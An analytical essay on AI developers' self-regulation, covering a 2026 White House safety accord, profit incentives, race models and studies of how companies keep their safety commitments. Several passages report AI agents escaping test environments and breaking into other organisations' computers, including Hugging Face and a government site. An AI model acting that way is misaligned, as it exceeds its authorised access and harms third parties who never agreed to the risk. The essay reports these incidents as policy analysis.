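# Can AI developers regulate themselves? Profit, engineers' incentives and the case for law

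## The argument and its terms

Under self-regulation, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems write their own safety rules, check whether they have kept them, and decide what happens when they have not. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's formal response to a run of AI safety failures. Many critics think self-regulation is unsound because developers, the companies that train advanced AI models, earn their money by building and selling those models, as do their engineers. These critics conclude that legislators, regulators and courts should make some of the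 decisions about what is safe instead.

### The White House accord

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the same meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

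Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. It will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems unprompted. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems they find. An external auditor or evaluator will separately assess the same controls. Finally, a committee of independent directors on the company's board will receive reports from everyone involved and see that management acts on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Rugaber and colleagues note that some of this was already company practice or an earlier promise; developers had also made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023.

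A voluntary commitment is a public safety promise with no legal penalty for breaking it, and the accord closely fits that description. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance, and no government certification of models. The accord also does not settle who the auditors will be or what they must test. Trump called the document "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that it may "over time" make sense to turn the four steps into law. They did not agree on how much more was needed. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a declaration that the job was done.

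The promises had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the signatories met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The promise of a board review is weaker, because the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates are an improvement, because anyone will be able to see on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, though not whether the auditor is any good. There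 is no deadline for completing an audit.

Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which defends the accord, points out that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, might punish a company that breaks public promises like these. This could happen, but the threat is limited because the agency would be enforcing each promise as the company worded it. A court would have little basis for judging whether a company's controls were "robust", and a company could lower its risk by promising less.

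In the summer before the accord, several developers reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers. In July OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, which had itself noticed the intrusion a week earlier. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed break-ins during their own tests. Anthropic had found its cases by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) also records a complaint from Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal an agent's intrusion into a government health-statistics site. On 28 September, the day before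 the signing, OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns.

### Who decides whether a model may be released

In that last episode, OpenAI's researchers raised the concern and OpenAI stopped the release. If its managers had decided to go ahead, nothing in the accord signed the next day would have allowed an outsider to stop them. This is the simplest form of self-regulation, in which the developer sets the standard, applies it, and chooses the consequence. An industry can also regulate itself collectively. For instance, the signatories could use their regular meetings to set a common release standard and agree to shun any member that ignored it.

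Under co-regulation, legislators set the goals and the penalties while companies or private bodies work out the detailed rules. For a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, a statute might require the developer to show before release that its agents stay within the systems they have permission to use. Engineers in a standards body would write the tests, a private auditor might run them, and a regulator could fine a company that released a model that had not passed. Most of the technical work would stay where it is now, but the developer would no longer have the final say on whether a model was fit to release.

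Statutory regulation goes further because a public authority writes the detailed rules, checks compliance and punishes breaches. The regulator's own examiners might test the model and block its release until they were satisfied. Some developers have called for binding rules of this general kind. The Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei has asked for regulation like that of cars, aircraft and drugs, but it complains that AI companies welcome regulation mainly when they have designed it.

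Actual schemes mix these elements, which makes them easy to misclassify. Self-regulation differs from the other two arrangements much more in who can act when a test goes badly than in who runs the test. The accord looks like co-regulation because it involves an external auditor, but the company chooses and hires that auditor, and the accord gives no official a duty or power to act on the findings. (The Cato Institute's analysis counts the free choice of auditor as a merit, because it avoids government licensing.) Government testing can mislead in the same way. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach. Testing a model gives officials information about it but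 does not by itself give them the power to refuse its release.

### Incentives and intentions

An incentive is a reward or penalty that makes one choice more attractive, whatever the chooser intends. The argument against self-regulation is about incentives, so it does not depend on anyone being insincere, although much of the public debate is about sincerity.

In the days around the accord, the two leading developers both raised safety concerns while courting investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was at the same time reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Anthropic's leaked prospectus, Basu writes, combined a path to a valuation above $2 trillion with a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic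 or existential risks to humanity". Altman and Anthropic may mean every word, but investors who pay such prices still expect products, which puts as much pressure on a sincere manager as on a cynical one. Similarly, OpenAI's statement after the Australian intrusion that its models "took actions we did not intend" was very probably true, but it left open whether the company had enough reason to prevent those actions.

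Critics do not always separate companies' motives for regulating themselves from the question of whether self-regulation works. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, suspects that Meta's earlier experiments in self-regulation served mainly to keep the government away. Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, raises a similar suspicion about Amodei's recent proposals. They may be right, but motives are hard to prove, and a company that wants to avoid regulation might behave well for that reason. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* uses this argument in its case for self-regulation, quoting the law professor Aram Gavoor's observation that companies govern themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention".

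If so, self-regulation works only as long as companies believe in the threat. Trump must have weakened that threat when he promised, on the day of the signing, that he would "never stifle" the growth of AI. Some of it remains, because Congress could still act, and Ramos points to a California law meant to create enforceable duties for developers.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

A decision to release a model involves two judgements that are easy to confuse. A risk estimate is a factual judgement about how likely and how bad a harm is, while an acceptable-risk decision is a value judgement about how much risk may be imposed, on whom, and for what benefit.

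Ramos mentions an Anthropic engineer who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of this decade above 10 percent. That is a risk estimate. It may be far too high or too low, and evidence can help us judge it. Altman made a value judgement when he told an interviewer, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times column, that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. No experiment could show whether he is right. Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one cares more about the patients a new model might help and the other about the people it might harm.

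This difference affects what a company's expertise entitles it to do. Suppose a developer's engineers found that a new model had a one in a thousand chance each year of shutting down a hospital network. They might well be the best people to estimate that risk, since they know the model and have the data, but knowing the risk gives them no special standing to decide that patients should live with it. Ramos objects to companies being the only ones "assessing the risks and deciding how much risk our societies should accept", and her objections to the two tasks need different support. The objection to companies alone assessing the risks is a worry about bias and error, which a more careful company could in principle meet, but the objection to their alone deciding how much risk to accept would remain even if their estimates were perfect.

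In practice, companies cannot simply settle the facts and leave the values to the public, because choosing which harms to measure and how much evidence is enough also involves values. For example, the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended access to computer systems as areas for monitoring, but not harm to children who use chatbots. A company that tested only for what the accord names would have decided which harms matter before its engineers estimated anything.

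### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case against leaving developers to judge their own safety runs as follows.

1. Developers bear only part of the harm that their systems may cause, so they have too little reason to prevent it.
2. Promises and company structures, such as boards and charters, do not reliably correct this.
3. The incentives of the engineers who build the systems do not correct it either.
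4. How much risk is acceptable is for the public to decide, and not for the people who profit from taking it.
5. Legislators, regulators and courts can do their part of the work at least as well as developers would do it alone.

Therefore law should take over part of the judgement about safety.

Four of the five premises are mainly empirical: whether developers pay for the harm they cause, whether their promises and boards restrain them, what engineers gain or lose by raising an alarm, and how well regulators perform. The fourth premise is moral, and no study of company behaviour could establish or refute it. The fifth also has a moral element, because "at least as well" needs a standard. A regulator can err by delaying a useful medical system for a year or by letting a dangerous system through, and how to weigh one mistake against the other is a moral question.

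The premises form two separate arguments. The first three together suggest that developers, left alone, will take too much risk. The fourth does not depend on them, because even a developer with excellent incentives and accurate estimates would be settling, on behalf of everyone else, a question that was not its to settle. Showing that a particular company behaves responsibly therefore answers only the first argument. Both arguments need the fifth premise, since one judge's bias is a poor reason to appoint a worse judge. The conclusion is modest, as it concerns only part of the judgement and is compatible with developers doing nearly all of the testing.

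Khan makes the legal case most forcefully. She holds that liability and consumer-protection law already apply to AI companies, and she wants Congress to add mandatory testing and independent supervision. Ramos argues from public responsibility, saying that companies produce while governments have the duty of care. Both see difficulties with the fifth premise. Ramos concedes that assessing new models quickly would take "massive public sector expertise" that governments have not yet built, and Khan says that even popular bipartisan measures fail in Congress.

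The Trump administration, by contrast, prefers self-policing and in effect denies that developers escape the consequences of their failures. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," Trump told reporters, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). His claim bears on the first premise and could be true of some harms and false of others. Losing customers after a scandal is a penalty, but whether it is enough depends on how large the harm was and who suffered it. Jade Leung, a researcher on AI governance, argued well before the accord that companies should take the lead in governing the technology. Her position mainly challenges the fifth premise. It is a stronger objection to detailed rules written by officials than to co-regulation, under which the companies would keep the technical work and lose only the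 final say.

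## How profit bears on safety decisions

Much writing on AI policy assumes that developers have too little reason to prevent the harm their systems may cause. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), for instance, lists a mismatch between developers' incentives and the public interest among the assumptions behind its proposals for regulation. The assumption needs an argument, because profit also gives a company reasons to be careful. Accidents drive customers away and bring lawsuits.

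Profit could still lead a company to take too much risk if it does not have to pay for harm to other people, if it is unable to pay, or if it expects a rival to take the same risk anyway. Suppose, for example, that a developer can release a new model now or spend six more months making it safe. Releasing early would earn an extra $1 billion but carry a 2 percent chance of an accident that did $100 billion of damage, say by shutting down hospitals and payment systems in several countries. The expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) is $2 billion, twice what the company would gain.

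### Harm to other people

An externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who profit from it. If nobody can make the developer pay for the accident, early release gains it $1 billion and costs it nothing, so it releases. Society as a whole loses $1 billion on average, because the accident costs an average of $2 billion. This can happen even if the managers aren't callous, because the $2 billion doesn't appear in the figures investors use to judge them.

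Outsiders can also benefit from a company's decision, so an externality does not always mean too much risk. The example assumes that the company's $1 billion is the whole benefit of early release. If hospitals and businesses gained another $3 billion from having the model sooner, beyond what they paid for it, early release would be worth the risk even though the developer had ignored the harm.

The size of the externality also depends on who gets hurt. A harmed customer can leave and may warn others, so the company loses business, but people who never dealt with the company have no business to take away. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. Most victims of a large accident like the one in the example would be in the same position.

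The usual legal remedy is liability, under which a court makes the company compensate its victims. A developer that expected to pay the full $100 billion would face an expected bill of $2 billion against a gain of $1 billion, so it would wait. This would not require any official to understand the model.

### Harm beyond what a company can pay

The remedy fails if the company cannot pay. Suppose the developer's assets and insurance come to $20 billion. A court could award $100 billion, but the company could pay only $20 billion, so its expected bill is 2 percent of that, or $0.4 billion. Early release now leaves it $0.6 billion better off. Victims would bear the other $80 billion of damage, or taxpayers would if a government stepped in. Lawsuits deter a company too little when the harm it might cause exceeds its assets and insurance, which is known as the judgement-proof problem.

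The limit also distorts smaller decisions. Suppose the developer is going to release early but could first spend $0.5 billion on safety work that halves the chance of the accident. The work would spare the public $1 billion of expected harm but save the company only $0.2 billion, so the company has no financial reason to do it. Work that instead halved the damage, from $100 billion to $50 billion, would save the company nothing, because it would still lose its whole $20 billion. Such a company has some financial reason to make accidents less likely, but it gains from reducing the damage only if the reduction is large enough for the company to survive.

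President Trump's remark that the companies themselves "are at stake" if something goes wrong is a fair reply to part of this argument. In the example, where early release brings a gain of $1 billion and a 2 percent chance of an accident, a company with more than $50 billion to lose in the accident would lose on average by releasing early. The leading developers are worth far more than that. If OpenAI's owners thought the accident would wipe out its reported valuation of $1.4 trillion, their expected loss would be $28 billion, which should be enough to make them forgo the gain.

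The reply is weaker when the potential gain is also larger, since the same owners might accept the same risk for $40 billion. It also holds only if victims could trace the harm to the company, or if investors would punish the company without a lawsuit. The fear of losing a high valuation may make owners careful, but it does not provide money to compensate the people harmed, because a valuation is an estimate of future profits and can disappear before victims collect any of it.

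### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional or historical characters, comes close to a real test of how profit affects safety decisions. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of the chatbots, died by suicide. Her lawsuit alleged that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued, and CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the lawsuits concern the suicides of two children, among other harms. It also reports that the company had reached preliminary settlements with five families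 before it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. These are allegations, and no court has found that the chatbots caused the deaths.

F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German article that relays Reuters' reading of the court papers, says that the five settlements with the families were neither final nor paid and that the sums were unknown. The company wants to resolve all legal claims against it in the bankruptcy, including those by state governments, so the families may have to share the available money with many others.

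Character.AI has little to divide among its creditors. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. On 2 December it announced two sales. A new company called Smirks and Pangs is to buy the app and the business for $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration that brings the bid to $32 million, as CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports. Disney is to pay $20 million and, according to the company's own announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), will receive a licence to some of the intellectual property and certain of the company's legal claims. A judge will consider both sales on 7 December. The official committee of unsecured creditors apparently wants to examine the sales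 more closely, since it has subpoenaed the former chief executive, who now works for Disney, according to Zigterman (2026), in *Disney CTO Subpoenaed As Character.AI Sale Hearing Looms*.

Together the sales would raise about $45 million. If creditors received all of that money and nothing else, they would get between 45 and 90 cents for each dollar owed, depending on where the liabilities fall within the company's estimated range. The families could easily receive less, because secured lenders and the costs of the case are normally paid first, and the company's estimate may not reflect what the lawsuits are worth. They could also receive more, because insurers might contribute and Google is a separate defendant. The bankruptcy does not automatically dispose of the claims against Google (F-NEWS). A victim who could sue only a small developer would be in a weaker position.

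Computing costs far above revenue also contributed to the collapse, perhaps more than the lawsuits did. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's report of the chief executive's court declaration, puts computing costs at $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, so the company might well have failed even without the lawsuits.

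The case is therefore better evidence about compensation than about deterrence. It shows that an AI company's billion-dollar valuation can shrink to tens of millions before people with serious claims against it might be paid. Showing weak deterrence would require evidence that managers took less care because they knew their company could never pay, and there is none. The company placed new limits on minors' use of the app while the lawsuits were under way, which suggests that legal pressure still had some effect. However, Google had rehired the founders in 2024, the year Garcia sued, so the people who made the early decisions were no longer running the company when it had to answer for them.

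### Competing with a rival

Now suppose a second developer has a similar model. If the first developer waits, the second will release early, win the same customers and run the same 2 percent risk. Waiting still costs the first developer $1 billion but no longer reduces the expected harm to the public, which is $2 billion either way. This is race pressure, the push to cut safety work because a rival may otherwise get ahead.

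Race pressure affects even a company that cares about the public as much as about its shareholders. Such a company would give up $1 billion to spare the public $2 billion in expected harm, but with the rival in the market, that sacrifice would no longer prevent the harm. A selfish company that had to pay in full for its own accidents would be less affected. It would still expect to lose $1 billion by releasing early, so it would leave both the customers and the lawsuits to its competitor. Race pressure therefore does particular damage to restraint based on good intentions, which is the kind self-regulation needs. A rule that bound both companies would make restraint worthwhile again, because they would lose $1 billion of profit between them and the public would avoid $2 billion of expected harm.

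"Someone else will do it anyway" is also an easy excuse, and the example makes it look stronger than it often is. If the first developer thought there was only a 40 percent chance that its rival would go ahead, waiting would reduce the expected harm by $1.2 billion and would be worth the cost. If each release carried a separate risk, a company that waited would remove the risk from its own release, whatever the other did. Companies do sometimes wait, as OpenAI did when it halted GPT-6.1 Astra in September while competing with Anthropic and Google for the same customers.

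The real sums at stake may be much larger than $1 billion. If a six-month delay took even 1 percent off OpenAI's valuation, its owners would lose $14 billion. Caution can therefore be expensive, though this is not evidence that OpenAI has skimped on safety.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even the prospect of an enormous disaster would not make everyone wait. In standard investment theory, the value of waiting rises with the cost of a mistake. The paper's model adds a large advantage for whoever comes first, and the fear of coming second then leads the players to deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be. To see how this can happen, suppose the damage in the worked example were $10 trillion instead of $100 billion. The expected harm would be $200 billion, but the public would face it whichever company released, so it would not affect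 the comparison.

The expected harm is irrelevant to a company's decision only if the company is certain that its rival won't wait. If that harm is $200 billion, a developer that cares about the public should wait if it sees even a 1 percent chance that its rival will wait too. Very large risks should therefore make agreement easier among companies that take them seriously, provided each can find out what the others intend.

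### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would choose in a race to build the first very powerful AI. In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

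Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and notes that a disaster is equally bad for every team. No team can gain by shifting the harm onto others, so the danger comes from the race itself.

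Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because it exchanges a rival's likely success, worth s(1 − e), for its own, worth s. But the trimming also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

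s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams reduce safety because a team that will probably lose has little to fear from its own recklessness, while cutting a corner improves its chances as much as before.

Now suppose that every team knows every capability. The leader's choice of safety level then depends on its lead, Δ, over the second-strongest team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. The leader can therefore be only as cautious as its lead allows, and the lead is usually small when there are many teams.

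The table shows the chance of disaster under these formulas when µ = 1, meaning a team can make up any gap in capability by abandoning its precautions.

| Enmity (e) | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Five teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities known | Five teams, capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 42% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 22% |

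Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the AI race more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has reason to drop precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams don't need to take. In that case, adding teams can reduce the danger if capability affects who wins much more than risk-taking does, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team.

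In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI researchers were close to the case of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Developers can now test one another's released models, which moves them towards the more dangerous case, in which they know one another's capabilities. This result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it is not a reason for companies to withhold their safety test results.

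The highest risk figures assume e = 1, a strange preference under which a team is indifferent between a rival's safe success and a disaster that ruins everyone, itself included. An executive whose company faced bankruptcy might come close to this if the disaster were moderate, and so might a government that feared a hostile power, but few people would feel that way about a disaster that could kill their own families. For most commercial rivals, e = 0.1 seems more believable. The risk is then much smaller, though it is still 22 percent with five teams that know each other's strength.

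The model also has one race, one winner and at most one disaster. Real developers release several models a year, share the market and can learn from minor failures, so they should lose less by being cautious than developers in the model do. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower the risk by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging, or agreeing to maintain a higher level of safety. Regular meetings like those in the White House accord might help with some of these steps, although without penalties each signatory would still be just as tempted to neglect safety.

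### When customers pay for safety

Protection against many everyday failures is part of what customers buy, whereas in the race model safety is purely a cost. A bank, for example, will not keep paying for a chatbot that insults its clients. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of market, and its results seriously challenge the view that profit always works against safety.

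In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The language model lowers the agencies' costs, but it sometimes misbehaves, for example by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training and bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency then decides whether to add its own safety training, and finally the agencies compete for customers. More training makes misbehavior rarer, with diminishing returns.

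Tsoy finds that the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors, which benefits that agency but not the industry. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that a small cut in one agency's accident costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the industry. Competition can also reduce investment in safety, because it lowers profits and leaves agencies less able to invest.

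The provider, by contrast, may invest too little in safety training, because the training benefits every agency but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $10 million and save each of ten agencies $2 million, or $20 million in all. If the provider's bargaining position let it keep 40 percent of that, it would collect only $8 million, so it would not do the training. The agencies would be willing to pay for it together, but each negotiates with the provider separately.

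A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic is in the provider's position whenever it sells access to its models to other businesses. The more encouraging finding is therefore mainly about developers' customers. Where a developer sells a chatbot directly to the public, it suffers the damage to its reputation itself, and its incentives are closer to those of the agencies. Having several providers would not obviously change the result either: Tsoy argues that it would lower their fees but leave their investment in safety much the same. (A legal minimum standard never reduces investment in this model, whereas in a simpler one by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari a weak rule can backfire.)

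Companies can also invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit and still invest too little. Tsoy's benchmark is market welfare, which adds consumers' gains from buying the product to the industry's profits but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. Tsoy includes that harm in an appendix, where the best level of investment could then be higher or lower. It could be lower because safer products cost less to supply and therefore sell more, and some of the products sold will still cause accidents however much companies invest.

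Most importantly, the paper excludes catastrophic risks and covers only lower-impact errors that become rarer in a predictable way as training data grows. Customers can punish developers for such errors because they see them often enough to compare products. They could not discover a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion accident by using the model for a month, and most of the damage would fall on people who were not customers. Tsoy's results give good reason to expect the market to reduce rude answers and bad advice, but we cannot infer from them whether it would prevent the accident in the worked example.

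This discipline can fail even for everyday harms if customers enjoy the feature that endangers them. Character.AI's active users spent an average of two hours a day talking to its chatbots, according to CNA. Some of the families who sued alleged that the chatbots had made their children emotionally dependent. If they are right, the feature that harmed some users also helped keep others coming back, and the company could not have expected customers to reward it for removing that feature.

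### From models to real companies

These models show what follows from certain assumptions. In the race model, the risk of disaster can be high even when every team fears it and calculates correctly, so excessive risk-taking doesn't require greedy or foolish managers. A model can also show which facts a dispute depends on. In the worked example, a developer with $20 billion to lose releases early and one with $60 billion to lose waits, so whether lawsuits deter a given company depends on how much it could lose and how likely a court would be to take it.

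No model can establish that OpenAI or Google is releasing its systems too early. The 2 percent in the example is invented, and nobody has measured the enmity between developers or how much speed they gain by cutting precautions. To learn whether race pressure affects a real company, one would have to look at its conduct, such as whether it shortens its safety tests when a competitor announces a release date.

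Competition makes the agencies in Tsoy's model more careful and usually makes the teams in the race model less careful, and both effects could occur within one company. Its staff might work hard to remove the failures that customers notice while neglecting the risk of a rare disaster, which no customer could detect. In that case, a good record on everyday failures would be weak evidence that the company handles catastrophic risks well.

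## Whether developers keep their safety commitments

A developer that expects commercial pressure can try to bind itself in advance. If it publicly promises to test every model for dangerous abilities, a manager who later wants to skip the tests has to consider the embarrassment of breaking that promise. Developers have made many such promises since 2023. Outsiders find it hard to tell how well developers have kept them, because most of the relevant conduct happens inside the companies and some of the promises are too vague to break.

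### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and to share what they learned about risks. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

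In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned this text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which cannot be right, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds.)

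A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well without saying so, especially as a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each indicator for weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger.

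Some of the scoring was also generous. Companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for labelling audio and images. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The 53 percent is therefore not an estimate of the share of promises kept, which could be higher or lower.

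The differences between indicators are more useful for the argument about profit, because they are roughly what one would expect if companies kept the promises that were profitable. All sixteen companies published what their models can do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

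Commercial incentives explain other results less well. Half the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, although a company has an interest in hearing about flaws and in advertising the reward. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies, even though they include the companies that compete hardest to build the most powerful models. They may feel more public scrutiny, or they may have more to report, since several of the low scorers do not mainly develop models.

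### What safety frameworks promise

The White House commitments were short and general. Since then, developers have put more detailed promises into safety frameworks, which are public policies on how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. In a typical framework, a company makes if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add certain protections before releasing it.

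The value of following a safety framework depends on how much the framework requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

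These industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores for a young industry are not very surprising. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion, which was 54 percent. Anthropic, for example, scored 75 percent for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. A company can hardly call a commitment impractical when a competitor has already made it. The 54 percent does not prove that a single company could take on all of these commitments at once. But the gap between actual and best scores was widest in governance, where many of the missing items, such as internal audit, are ordinary practice elsewhere.

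The study's findings about wording matter more than the totals. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Most companies also keep their discretion over major steps, with phrases such as "may consider". A company that promises to consider a pause if the risk becomes severe could release almost anything without breaking that promise, because it decides what is severe and only has to think about pausing. We would therefore learn very little from a perfect record of compliance with such a framework.

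However, Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They also gave credit for having a commitment without judging how good it was. Their results are good evidence that the frameworks leave companies a lot of freedom, but they don't show how companies use it.

### How the promises change

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every retrievable public version of the twelve developers' frameworks and classified 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would publish, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as its changelog or announcement,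 would learn about each material change.

Three of the changes in the study show how this works.

| Company | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | The company's own account | Zhu's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Do not release a model rated "high" risk | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down | States the change | Announced |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | Mentions "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
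| OpenAI | Continue to give outside researchers and governments access for testing | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | No mention | Silent |

Microsoft disclosed in its changelog that the schedule had changed, but not that the meetings could now be half as frequent. If these three changes made up a single revision, the strict rate of silence, which counts a partial announcement as silent, would be two in three. The lenient rate, which does not, would be one in three. Across the eight revisions for which companies published an account, 64 percent of the 392 material changes were silent by the strict measure and 30 percent by the lenient one.

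These rates exclude the revisions that companies disclosed most and least fully. xAI published no account of four revisions, so there was nothing to compare. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, which Zhu treats as fully disclosed.

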